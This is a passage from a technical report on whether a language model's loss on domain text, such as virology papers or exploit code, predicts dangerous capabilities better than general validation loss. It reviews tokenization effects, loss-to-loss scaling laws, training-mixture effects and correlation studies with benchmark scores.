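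This is a problem for virology, which uses many such words. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, found the largest effect in their tests when they evaluated a model trained on news on abstracts of scientific papers. Summing over alternative tokenizations lowered perplexity by 1.9 per cent, but lowered the loss by only about 0.4 per cent. They also found that a repeated word has a much higher loss when its second appearance is split differently from its first. Since most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, a gene name in brackets may be split differently from the same name in running text, which would raise the model's loss.

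Even a 2 per cent error on a loss of 0.5 bits per character is only 0.01 bits. That is several times the variation in loss between Huang and colleagues' large samples of web text, but about an eighth of the difference in gap between Qwen 7B and the Llama models.

Several recent methods convert a tokenized model's predictions into predictions about bytes, which would remove the ambiguity. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) does this exactly for models that use byte-pair encoding. Other versions save computation by approximating, and *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) illustrates the resulting error with the word "Tiramisu". Suppose the model has read "Tiram" and its candidates for the next token include "is", "isu" and "isk". To predict the byte after "is", the approximation keeps only the longer tokens, "isu" and "isk". It drops the token "is", which had a probability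 of 0.125 and could have been followed by a token beginning with "u". Recovering that probability requires running the model again. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) instead tracks a limited set of candidate tokenizations and adds up their probabilities. Most of its computation goes to running the model each time a candidate reaches the end of a token.

The opposite remedy, used in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), is to restrict a model to the default tokenization. The byte-level methods are mainly used to generate text or to train one model from another, but the same probabilities would give a loss that doesn't depend on how the text was split into tokens. The tokenizer's head start would remain, because it is part of what the model predicts.

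### Matching the context and the first token

A model predicts text better when its input includes more of the preceding text, so a model with a longer context window (the amount of text it can process at once) has an advantage on long documents. Huang and colleagues gave every model a window of 1,900 tokens, because the questions in their benchmarks all fitted within 2,048, and moved it forward 512 tokens at a time. In the usual form of this method, each step scores only the new tokens, so every token scored after the first window has at least 1,388 tokens before it.

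The same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text under different tokenizers. A window of 1,900 tokens holds 7,600 bytes for model A in the example above and 9,500 for model B, so part of B's advantage could come from having more context. A fixed token window also tends to hold less code than prose, which puts exploit code at a disadvantage against a prose control. Fixing the window in bytes and letting the number of tokens vary would be fairer. The right length depends on the ability being measured. A scientific paper of 40,000 characters is far longer than Huang and colleagues' window, so the methods section would be outside the window when the model processed the results.

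The first token of a document has no text before it. Some models use a special marker at the start of every text and can predict the first token from that. Others have no such marker, and evaluation software may then leave the first token out of the score. If the loss on that token is 10 bits, leaving it out changes the result by 0.05 bits per byte on a 200-byte fragment of exploit code, which matters, but by a negligible 0.00025 on a 40,000-byte paper. Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving every model the same opening passage and scoring only the bytes after it.

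### Bytes and characters

For plain English, bits per byte and bits per character are almost the same, since UTF-8, the standard encoding, stores an English letter in one byte. It uses two bytes for a Russian letter and three for most Chinese characters, so a loss of 3 bits per character on Chinese text is about 1 bit per byte. Switching units multiplies every model's loss on a given text by the same constant, so it doesn't change the models' ranking, but it does change comparisons between texts in different scripts. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models get as low as 1.83 bits per byte on Russian, against 3.24 on English, partly because Russian letters take up more bytes.

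This problem would affect an evaluator who compared loss on Chinese or Russian write-ups of software attacks with loss on an English control. Per-character loss doesn't solve it either, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe an earlier approach to comparing languages, which divided the loss on each text by the length of its English translation. It is simpler to use a control in the same language as the domain text.

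### Every kind of text has its own floor

In Chirkova and colleagues' tests, BLOOM had a loss of 0.51 bits per character on Python and 0.90 on transcribed English speeches. Python's irreducible loss is probably well below that of speech, because its grammar is rigid, programmers reuse the same names throughout a file, and much of the layout follows from the lines above. Any competent model will therefore have a lower loss on Python, so the difference doesn't show that BLOOM is better at programming than at reading English.

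Huang and colleagues' results show that comparing losses on different texts would be misleading. Falcon 7B, the weakest coder they tested, solved only 8.5 per cent of the coding problems, but its loss on Python was 0.393 bits per character, lower than any of their models achieved on web text. The lowest loss on web text was 0.527, achieved by the much larger Llama-2 70B.

The lowest achievable loss can also differ within a domain. If random hexadecimal strings make up 5 per cent of a set of exploit code, they add 0.2 bits per byte that no model can remove, which is comparable to a good model's total loss on ordinary Python. Deleting the random strings before scoring would make real improvements easier to see, but some hexadecimal in exploits is machine code that a skilled reader can follow, and that should stay.

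Nobody knows the floor for either text, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach on it, so the gap between control loss and domain loss is only meaningful when compared between models or over time. Those comparisons can also mislead. Suppose a control text has a loss of 0.52 and a floor of 0.50, while the domain text has a loss of 0.35 and a floor of 0.20. Scaling up the model can lower the control loss by at most 0.02, but it can lower the domain loss by 0.15. The gap could then grow from 0.17 to 0.30 without any special training on the domain. An evaluator has to know how the two losses normally change together as models grow to distinguish this effect from unusual strength in the subject.

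## Training data mixtures and predicting one loss from another

General validation loss is an average weighted by the data mixture, the proportions of web pages, code, papers and other sources in the training data. The average can fall because the model has become better at predicting text or because the text has changed.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 bits per byte on web text and 0.50 on code. With a mixture of 90 per cent web text and 10 per cent code, its general validation loss is

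$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.86.$$

The developer then raises the share of code to 30 per cent and draws a new validation set from the new mixture. If the next model has the same loss as the old one on each kind of text, its general loss is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78. On the early scaling law with an exponent of 0.050, it would take about seven times the computation to lower the general loss that much, yet the model has not improved on either kind of text. A developer can avoid this false sign of progress by keeping the old validation set and scoring both models on it.

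The weights also depend on whether loss is measured per token or per byte. If 10 per cent of a mixture's tokens are code, at 3.7 bytes each, and the rest are prose, at 5.1 bytes each, only about 7.5 per cent of its bytes are code. The weights for an average in bits per byte must therefore be shares of bytes.

Even on a fixed validation set, the general loss barely reflects improvement on a small subject. If virology makes up 0.1 per cent of the text and a new model's loss on it is 0.20 bits per byte lower, the general loss falls by only 0.0002. That improvement on virology would be nearly three times Llama-1's improvement on Python between 7 and 65 billion parameters. The fall in general loss is a tenth of the variation that Huang and colleagues found between samples of 131 million characters.

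In practice, a model's losses on different texts move together much more closely than arithmetic requires. Arithmetic alone would allow a model to become excellent at virology, or forget it entirely, without any visible change in its general loss.

### A curve from one loss to another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models to find out how closely. They used six training sets, including general web pages, a collection weighted towards mathematics and a set made up entirely of code, and trained 88 models on each. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters and all used the same tokenizer, so losses in nats per token are comparable. For a given training set, they found that a model's loss on some other text follows its training loss along a curve that they call a shifted power law:

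$$L_1 = K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_{1|0}.$$

- L₀ is the model's loss on the kind of text it trained on, and L₁ is the same model's loss on the other text.
- E₀ is the irreducible loss on the training text.
- E₁|₀ is the loss on the other text that would remain if the model had unlimited size and unlimited amounts of the *training* text. It is a floor for that training set, and a model that trained on the other text directly could go below it.
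- K sets the scale. When the training loss is 1 nat above its floor, the other loss is K nats above its own.
- κ (kappa) sets the bend. At 1 the curve is a straight line.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated the two floors from ordinary scaling laws, so they had only K and κ left to fit. Here is the curve with invented values, E₀ = 2.0, E₁|₀ = 1.2 and K = 0.9:

| Training loss L₀ | L₁ with κ = 1.3 | L₁ with κ = 0.7 |
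|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 2.50 | 1.57 | 1.75 |
| 2.25 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

When κ is 1.3, each 0.10 reduction in training loss lowers the other loss by 0.107 at first and by 0.087 later. When κ is 0.7, the effect grows from 0.069 to 0.085. If κ is 1.3, a straight line through the first two rows predicts a loss of 1.30 for the third, which is too low, so the next model will be worse at the subject than predicted. If κ is 0.7, the line predicts 1.58 and the model will be better than predicted, which is the more worrying error when the subject is hazardous.

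The 0.88 to 1.13 range that Brandfonbrener and colleagues report for κ comes from a slightly different comparison. They paired models with equal numbers of parameters and training tokens, trained the two models on different datasets, and scored each on its own training text. Both extremes come from the same two datasets, the code set and a broad mixture called SlimPajama, compared in opposite directions (1 divided by 1.13 is about 0.88). Loss therefore falls at nearly the same rate on code and on mixed text when models train on them directly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues still warn against treating κ as 1, because straight-line fits extrapolated substantially worse.

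Most curves comparing a single model's losses on two kinds of text were again nearly straight. The main exceptions were the curves for models trained on web pages with little or no code and scored on code. Those curves show strongly diminishing returns, so even a very good model of English gains little on code.

The floors also depend on the training set. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to an everyday scene, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues scored it by the loss on the correct ending. They estimated a floor of 2.12 nats for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, and 2.48 for models trained only on code. If those estimates are right, no amount of scaling would bring the code models' loss down to the FineWeb-Edu floor.

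The curves for exam questions bent the other way. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, κ was 0.36, and on the science and technology part of MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it was 0.53. With the fitted ARC-Easy values, lowering the training loss from 3.0 to 2.5 lowers the loss on the answers by about 1.0, and a further drop of 0.25 lowers it by another 0.76. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions may belong to a rare part of the training text that only larger models or longer training runs fit. Specialised virology is also rare in most training text. If they are right, its loss would fall more slowly than general loss at first and then quickly, though nobody seems to have fitted that curve.

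### How far the curves extrapolate

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the curves on six larger models, one for each training set. Each had 3.3 billion parameters and was trained with 20 times the computation of the largest runs used for fitting. The fits mostly held up. In a second experiment, they used one large model trained on FineWeb-Edu and a few small models trained on each new set to predict the test losses of a large model trained on the new set. Narrow targets were harder to predict than broad ones. The error was between 1 and 2 per cent on HellaSwag, but 10 per cent on ARC-Easy even with their best method. Llama-1's loss on Python fell by 19 per cent between 7 and 65 billion parameters, so a 10 per cent error could hide, or falsely suggest, about half the improvement from that increase in size.

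Brandfonbrener and colleagues think that poor estimates of the irreducible losses cause many of their failed fits. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same scaling law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four small model sizes. The fits agreed well near the data but gave widely different irreducible losses. A loss-to-loss curve is therefore least trustworthy for models much stronger than those used to fit it, which is where a warning system would have to use it.

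### Why one loss can determine another

It isn't obvious that a model's loss on web text is enough to predict its loss on virology text. Loss depends on at least the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. A large model trained on little data and a small model trained on a lot can have the same loss on web text, but they might differ on virology.

The scaling law that Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted shows when they would not. With N parameters and D training tokens, it can be written as

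$$L_0 = E_0 + u^{\beta}, \qquad u = \left(\frac{A}{N}\right)^{\alpha/\beta} + \frac{B}{D},$$

where A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Size and data affect the loss only through u, which shrinks as either grows. If the loss on a second text depends on the same u, then

$$L_1 = E_{1|0} + K\,u^{\kappa\beta},$$

and replacing u^β with L₀ − E₀ gives the shifted power law. The loss on web text reveals u, and u determines the loss on the other text, however the developer divided the effort between size and data.

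This works only if model size and data trade off in the same way for both texts. The separate fits for the six training sets suggest that they roughly do, because in every set the best model size grew with computation raised to a power between 0.50 and 0.52. But six large corpora are a poor guide to a rare subject. Virology contains many isolated facts, such as which protein binds to which receptor, and a small model may lack the room to store them however often they appear in its training data. If so, virology loss would depend more on model size than web-text loss does. A large model and a small one with the same general loss would then have different virology losses, and domain loss would add information even with the mixture fixed. None of these studies tests a subject narrow enough to settle this.

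### What moves the curve

All models in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* share one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked which of a developer's choices shift the curve relating one loss to another. They trained models of up to about 420 million parameters from scratch, changing one choice at a time. They also included published models of up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training). The architectures included Llama, a transformer like most language models, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. They used bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers.

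Changing the training data made by far the largest difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the area between the curves before and after each change, over a range of 2 bits per byte. The area was 0.22 for training data, 0.01 for the tokenizer, and 0.02 for architecture, model size, context length or optimizer settings. The average distance between the curves over this range was therefore about 0.11 bits per byte for training data and 0.01 or less for the other changes. The 0.11 figure is similar to the 0.09 by which Qwen 7B's gap between web text and Python exceeded that of the Llama models.

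Mayilvahanan and colleagues also published losses for individual models, which show the effect more directly. The models below have 417 or 421 million parameters, and each was trained on about 8 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or C4, an older and less selective collection of web pages. Losses are per token, and for the three tests they are measured on the correct answer.

| Architecture and training data | Average of five broad texts | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
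|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models, one trained on educational pages and the other on C4, have the same average loss on broad text, but their losses on MMLU answers differ by about 3 nats. The model trained on educational pages therefore gave the correct answer tokens roughly 22 times the probability. The C4 model was slightly ahead on HellaSwag. Replacing Llama with Mamba and keeping the same training data changed the losses much less than changing the data did.

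The MMLU results are also a reason for caution about relying on general loss, even when the training data stays the same. A slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu, with 365 million parameters, had an average loss of 3.67 on the broad texts and 3.52 on MMLU. Going from 365 to 417 million parameters lowered the average by 0.09 and the MMLU loss by 1.28. Mamba's MMLU loss dropped by almost as much between similar sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either MMLU loss falls extremely steeply at that point as general loss falls, or size matters more for these questions than the averages suggest. A change this abrupt may also have more to do with recognising the format of an exam question than with knowledge. If the curve is that steep, general loss may determine the loss on a narrow subject in principle but predict it badly in practice, because a tiny error in general loss becomes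 a large error in the prediction.

The power law has some smaller exceptions. Models trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection, and models trained on a version with duplicates removed lie on slightly different curves, so even routine cleaning can count as a change of data. In the tokenizer comparison, a group of published models departed from the main curves, perhaps because they use the same internal table to read tokens and to predict them. The power law also fits badly at high losses, early in training, but it did fit Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though Mamba never did better than guessing on them.

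### One corpus, many ways of training on it

Two studies from 2026 kept the corpus the same and changed how models were trained on it. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus. They extended the training either by repeating the text, for up to 64 passes in some runs, or by having a small language model paraphrase each document in another format, such as a list of questions or a table. They measured each model's validation loss on a fixed sample of 5 million held-out documents and scored it on two groups of tests. For coding, arithmetic and trivia, they measured the loss on the correct answers, and for five easier tests, they measured accuracy. When they plotted each group's average against validation loss, the repeated and paraphrased runs all fell on one curve. They base their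 claim that general loss is a sufficient statistic on this result.

Repeating the whole corpus 64 times leaves the curve in place, but removing duplicates from the Pile moves it. This is probably because repetition keeps the corpus's subjects in the same proportions, while removing duplicates cuts some kinds of document more than others. If so, the proportions matter more than the exact text, since even paraphrases didn't move the curve. But averages over several tests can hide movement in any one of them.

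*Small-Scale Experiments* describes the same pattern as a correspondence between perplexity and capability, and uses it as a routine check. The check compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale their internal signals, one of which was much harder to train well. Their accuracy on tests such as ARC-Easy followed a common trend when plotted against pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues point out that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and call this perhaps the most important limitation of their method.

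Losses on different subjects can fall at different rates as models grow, even when the training mixture is fixed. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The drop in loss from small to large was about 2.4 times the drop from small to medium for mathematics, and about 4.3 times for knowledge. If the loss on both subjects had fallen by 0.10 from small to medium, it would have fallen by 0.24 on mathematics and 0.43 on knowledge from small to large, and the gap between the two losses would have changed by 0.19 with no change in the data. They attribute this to how a model divides its limited capacity among subjects, which shifts as the model grows.

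So an evaluator should compare the gap between virology and general biology loss with the gap the old curve predicts at the model's current general loss, not with a fixed threshold.

### When the mixture changes

A formula that predicted the loss on each subject from the training mixture would spare developers from measuring domain loss. Researchers have proposed several, but the formulas differ on whether the mixture affects how fast loss falls with more data or a larger model, which matters for early warning. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes an additive law in which the mixture sets the loss floor but does not affect how fast the loss falls. If that were right, a developer could compare two mixtures on small models and expect the same difference between large ones. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) adds a joint law in which the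 benefits of size and data depend on the mixture. The joint law always fits the training runs better, but this is weak evidence for it because it has more adjustable constants.

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a reason to model the training mixture and scale jointly. It analyses 52 openly available models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters whose training mixtures are public, including a family trained with and without certain sources. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the part of the loss that more data can remove falls as a power of the amount of data, with an estimated exponent of 0.45 under the full mixture and 0.18 without code. Ten times the data would leave 35 per cent of that part with code in the mixture and 66 per cent without it, and a hundred times would leave 13 and 44 per cent. The ratio between the two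 grows with scale, so a small pilot would understate the effect of leaving out code.

Their results also show that model size and the amount of training data predict a specialised ability poorly when mixtures vary. A standard scaling law based only on the numbers of parameters and tokens explained 41 per cent of the variation between models on HumanEval and 20 per cent on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Adding the mixture raised these figures to 92 and 88 per cent. All four figures are for models left out of the fitting, but Hamidieh and colleagues describe the results as associations, because the models differ in other ways too and the range of mixtures is narrow. As a step towards a causal test, they trained new models on the mixtures that their analysis rated best and worst, and the results followed the predicted order.

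Performance on a subject also depends on more than that subject's share of the training data. In the same analysis, mathematics had a larger positive coefficient for the coding tests than code did (1.34 against 0.47 on HumanEval), and books and encyclopedias slowed progress on those tests. A developer might therefore lower the loss on exploit code by adding mathematics, even with no new exploits in the data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) mentions a consistent theoretical result from 2025, that training on proportions different from those of the test text almost always improves the test result.

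No formula captures all of this yet. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which none of the methods for choosing a mixture consistently beat giving every source an equal share. Chen and colleagues blamed the formulas' failure to represent interactions between sources. Li, Gu and Zhang report better predictions from a law that combines the mixture with model size:

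$$L = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{s_i^{\alpha_i}\, M^{\beta_i}}.$$

Here M is the size of the model, sᵢ is the share of the training data that bears on component i of the validation text, and C, Kᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ are fitted constants. Suppose a developer triples the share of virology from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, virology has 0.20 bits per byte of removable loss, and its α is 0.1. Tripling the share divides the removable loss by 3^0.1, or about 1.12, which lowers the loss on virology by 0.02. The general loss on the old validation text, which developers watch, falls by only 0.00002, so it barely reflects the change that matters most for the hazard.

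### When domain loss adds information

Among models of different sizes trained on the same data mixture, general loss already reflects most of what domain loss would show, so adding domain loss should hardly improve predictions of success on hazardous tasks. The main reasons for doubt are the steep jump on MMLU and the possibility that model size affects loss on rare facts more than loss on most text. Both are reasons to measure domain loss anyway, since it is easy to measure.

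However, developers rarely keep the mixture fixed for long. They license new archives, buy or generate more code, and remove duplicates more aggressively. Some filter out hazardous papers, as a later section describes. Many switch to a richer mixture towards the end of pretraining, a phase called mid-training, and *SuperValid* includes such a switch. After any of these changes, the old curve may no longer apply, and the only reliable way to find out is to measure the domain loss directly. Outside evaluators always have this problem, because they compare models from companies that keep their mixtures secret.

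Domain loss is a good replacement for missing information about the training data, at least on ordinary tests. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues plotted models' error rates on a test against training loss, each of the six training sets produced its own trend. When they plotted error rates against loss on the test's correct answers, models from all six sets fell roughly on one trend, so knowing the training set added little information. This may not hold for loss on virology papers, because text from a domain is less closely related to a test than the test's correct answers are.

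The most informative number is probably the difference between the measured domain loss and the value that the old curve predicts. Take the invented curve with κ = 1.3, fitted to a developer's earlier models. A model trained on a new mixture has a general loss of 2.25 on the old validation text, so the curve predicts a domain loss of 1.35, but the developer measures 1.28. On the old curve, a model would reach 1.28 only when its general loss had fallen to about 2.16. With the exponents that Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted for FineWeb-Edu, this would take about nine times the training computation. The small difference in domain loss is therefore equivalent to a ninefold larger training run on the old mixture. This conversion is sensitive to the estimated floors, so the developer should trust the direction and rough size of the shift more than the multiple.

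A developer could detect such a shift before the model is finished. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, checkpoints from one training run lie on the same curve as the later and larger models trained on the same data. A developer who scores early checkpoints on virology text and on the old validation set could therefore see that the run is on a new curve. The very earliest checkpoints are no use for this, because the power law fits worst at high losses, but the fit should become reliable while most of the run still remains, leaving the developer time to decide how to respond.

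## Does loss on domain text predict task success better than general loss?

A domain loss that falls further than expected matters only if the model has also become better at tasks in that domain. Researchers have tested whether domain loss predicts task performance for ordinary abilities such as programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Among base models from different developers, loss on text from the same domain as the task predicts scores much better than loss on web text does. Among models with extra training in reasoning, neither predicts scores well, and the losses on individual tokens seem to matter more than the average.

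### Correlations within a subject

Huang and colleagues measured the loss of 31 base models on web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They compared each loss with scores on matching benchmarks: five of knowledge and common sense, three of coding and four of mathematics. Nineteen of the models were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics.

The correlation between loss and average score was −0.935 for knowledge, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The line missed the average scores by about 2 points out of 100 for knowledge, 4 for coding and 3 for mathematics. These are close fits for models that differ in tokenizer, architecture and training data.

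HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU partly measure loss themselves, because they take the option a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. This could explain some of their correlation with loss. But the correlation was also strong on tests that require written answers, at −0.951 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and between −0.90 and −0.95 on all three coding tests.

Correlations were weaker when the text did not match the task, such as when loss on web pages was used to predict mathematics scores or loss on code to predict knowledge scores. A closer match helped even within one subject. MMLU scores correlated at −0.890 with loss on web text and −0.930 with loss on a small collection of textbooks, which resemble the exam more closely. The difference is small given how few models were tested, and the textbooks came from the internet, so some models may have trained on them.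 When models solved mathematical word problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone. Predicting performance on a hazardous task that needs both laboratory knowledge and data analysis might similarly require a mixture of texts.

Some models were far from the line. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, two code models, have nearly the same loss on Python, at 0.262 and 0.268 bits per character, but DeepSeek-Coder solved 46.6 per cent of the coding problems and CodeLlama 32.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-Coder's developers trained it on private data resembling the tests, but they had no way to check. In mathematics, Qwen 72B and AI21's Jamba have losses of 0.415 and 0.417, but Qwen scored 58.1 and Jamba 42.7. The Qwen models had probably trained on some of the problems.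 If a model scored this far above the line on a hazardous task, the gap would be harmless if the model had memorised the questions, but if the cause was targeted practice, the model would have an ability that an alarm based on loss misses.

The test format also affects how well loss predicts scores. For their main results, Huang and colleagues hid the answer options in MMLU so that models could not benefit from practice with multiple-choice questions. When they used the standard format, which shows the options, the Yi and Qwen models gained nearly 20 points on average while Llama-1 7B lost 8, and the correlation with loss became much weaker. Loss therefore predicted what the models knew better than it predicted how well they handled the multiple-choice format. Other abilities that depend on using knowledge in a particular format could be equally hard to predict from loss.

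Huang and colleagues left out weak models because those models' scores are mostly noise, and this is the most serious limitation for early warning. They warn that the relation may not hold for models in which an ability has yet to emerge, which is when a warning would be useful.

### What domain loss has to add

A high correlation may only reflect a model's general quality. The partial correlation deals with this. It measures how closely domain loss and scores are related after removing whatever general loss can predict about each of them. With D for domain loss, G for general loss and S for the task score, it is

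$$r_{DS\cdot G} = \frac{r_{DS} - r_{GS}\,r_{DG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GS}^2)(1-r_{DG}^2)}},$$

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three quantities.

Suppose domain loss correlates with task scores at −0.95, general loss correlates with them at −0.90, and the two losses correlate with each other at 0.95. The partial correlation between domain loss and scores, controlling for general loss, is then −0.70. General loss alone accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding domain loss raises this to 90 per cent. If domain loss instead correlated with scores at −0.87, the partial correlation would be only −0.11, and adding domain loss would explain only about 0.2 percentage points more of the variation. Yet a study that reported only the −0.87 would seem to strongly support domain loss.

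Huang and colleagues published every model's losses and scores but didn't calculate partial correlations. The table below gives those correlations for their general-purpose models, using loss on web text as a proxy for general loss. The mathematics column leaves out the three Qwen models, as Huang and colleagues did.

| | Coding (19 models) | Mathematics (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching loss and score | −0.94 | −0.97 |
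| Web-text loss and score | −0.62 | −0.79 |
| Matching loss and web-text loss | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Matching loss and score, given web-text loss | −0.90 | −0.91 |

In both subjects, loss on matching text clearly improves predictions of task success over general loss alone. Falcon 7B and Qwen 7B, for example, have almost identical losses on web text, but Qwen has a much lower loss on Python and solved about three times as many of the coding problems.

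Domain loss also improves predictions for models left out of the fitting. When each of the 19 models' coding scores is predicted from a line fitted to the other 18, the typical error is 8.8 points using web-text loss alone and 4.1 points using both web-text loss and domain loss. Guessing the average score of the other 18 gives a typical error of 10.7 points. With both losses, the two largest errors were for DeepSeek 67B, which scored 9 points higher than predicted, and Jamba, which scored 10 points lower.

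Within a single model family, domain loss no longer predicts task success better than general loss. The four sizes of Llama-1 were trained on the same data mixture, and their coding scores have a correlation of −0.99 with web-text loss and −0.98 with Python loss. Four models is a very small sample, but the result is what we would expect from the loss-to-loss laws.

Several things could make the advantage of domain loss look larger than it is. The web pages used to measure general loss contain less code than the broad mixture a developer would use. If Python makes up 30 per cent of the general text, the correlation between general loss and coding scores strengthens from −0.62 to −0.77, still well short of the −0.94 for loss on code. This matters less for virology, which would make up a tiny share of any general sample. The Qwen models may also have trained on coding tests, and excluding them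 weakens the partial correlation for coding from −0.90 to −0.85. The usual formula gives a range of −0.75 to −0.96 for the −0.90 figure, but it assumes 19 independent models. These models come from only nine series, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Text written to match the tests

Sun and colleagues went further in matching text to tests by generating the text from the tests. Their method, SuperValid, has four steps:

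1. A language model reads benchmark questions from one domain and lists the concepts and kinds of reasoning they require.
2. A search tool finds passages about each concept in a large collection of web pages.
3. A second language model discards passages that are only loosely related to the concept.
4. The language model from the first step rewrites what remains into new text, with explanations, questions and worked solutions at several levels of difficulty.

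Researchers collected 86,102 pieces of text from 16 benchmarks in six domains: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion and reasoning. For each domain, they measured the loss of open base models from several developers and fitted an S-shaped curve relating average score to loss.

In the knowledge domain, the full method had a mean squared error of 0.00067. The two shortcuts had larger errors, 0.0023 for web passages used as found and 0.0073 for benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in. The typical errors are therefore about 2.6, 4.8 and 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. These errors seem to be measured on the same models used to fit each curve, so they probably understate the error on a new model.

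Sun and colleagues found that loss on the benchmark questions was the worst predictor of task success among the texts they compared. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, however, found that models with different training data fell on roughly one trend when loss was measured on a test's correct answers. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues scored the whole filled-in question, so most of the loss came from the question's wording and little from the answer. A text can therefore be on the right subject and still predict an ability poorly if most of its tokens have little to do with that ability.

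In intermediate mathematics, Sun and colleagues also found that text generated from all three of the domain's benchmarks gave lower errors than text generated from only one, both for mathematics and for other domains. An evaluator who generated hazardous text from a single test would risk measuring the peculiarities of that test.

Sun and colleagues also tested a change in training mixture, like those developers make late in pretraining. They trained a model on 2 trillion tokens, increased the share of synthetic text halfway through, and measured both ordinary validation loss and loss on the SuperValid text every 25 billion tokens. Ordinary validation loss jumped at the switch, and the curve relating it to scores in the first half no longer held in the second. The relation between SuperValid loss and scores stayed consistent. This was one run with one kind of switch, and adding synthetic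 text differs from adding hazardous papers. Still, the result agrees with the comparison between companies, where loss on text chosen for the ability remained informative as the training data varied.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the benchmarks it is meant to predict. They generate the text from the benchmark questions and measure ability as the average score on the same benchmarks, so part of the close fit may come from shared wording and topics. An independent check would generate text from some benchmarks and predict scores on others that measure the same ability. The dependence would also be a practical problem for hazardous tasks, because writing the text would require a good test of the dangerous ability, and anyone with such a test could simply run it. The text would still be useful while a model scores zero on the test, provided that the relation between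 loss and ability holds at that stage, which Sun and colleagues did not examine for any hazardous ability.

### Reasoning models

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against relying on loss. They tested 18 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, all post-trained to reason at length before answering. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and competitive programming.

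Patel and colleagues measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which two measures rank the models. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking the models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text gave an average correlation of 0.36 with their true order. They also had three strong open models write solutions to the benchmark problems, and treated these as expert solutions. A weighted loss on these solutions, which gives more weight to tokens that the expert model assigned a higher probability, reached only 0.33.

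With 18 models, 0.36 and 0.33 are indistinguishable, but the result still counts against domain loss. Solutions to the test problems are about as close to the task as text can be, yet loss on them predicted success no better than loss on random web pages. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ordinary unweighted loss on the solutions was a worse predictor than web-text loss, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.52 respectively.

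This doesn't contradict the results for base models, because post-training can improve reasoning without lowering loss, and the 18 models had gone through six different kinds of post-training. Writing style may also have affected the losses. Twelve of the models started from Qwen base models, and one of the three solution writers was also a Qwen model, so some models may have had lower loss on the solutions because the style was familiar, not because they were more skilled.

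Patel and colleagues extracted useful information from the solutions by measuring more than the loss. They took the last 1,000 tokens of each solution and scored each model's predictions in ten ways, including the loss, whether the model ranked the expert's token first, and how widely it spread its probability over other tokens. They averaged each score with eight different sets of token weights, which gave 80 measures from a single pass through the text. They chose among these using the models' results on four benchmarks and tested the choice on the other two. The best single measure reached a correlation of 0.54, a combination of three reached 0.78, and a learned combination of all 80 reached 0.81.

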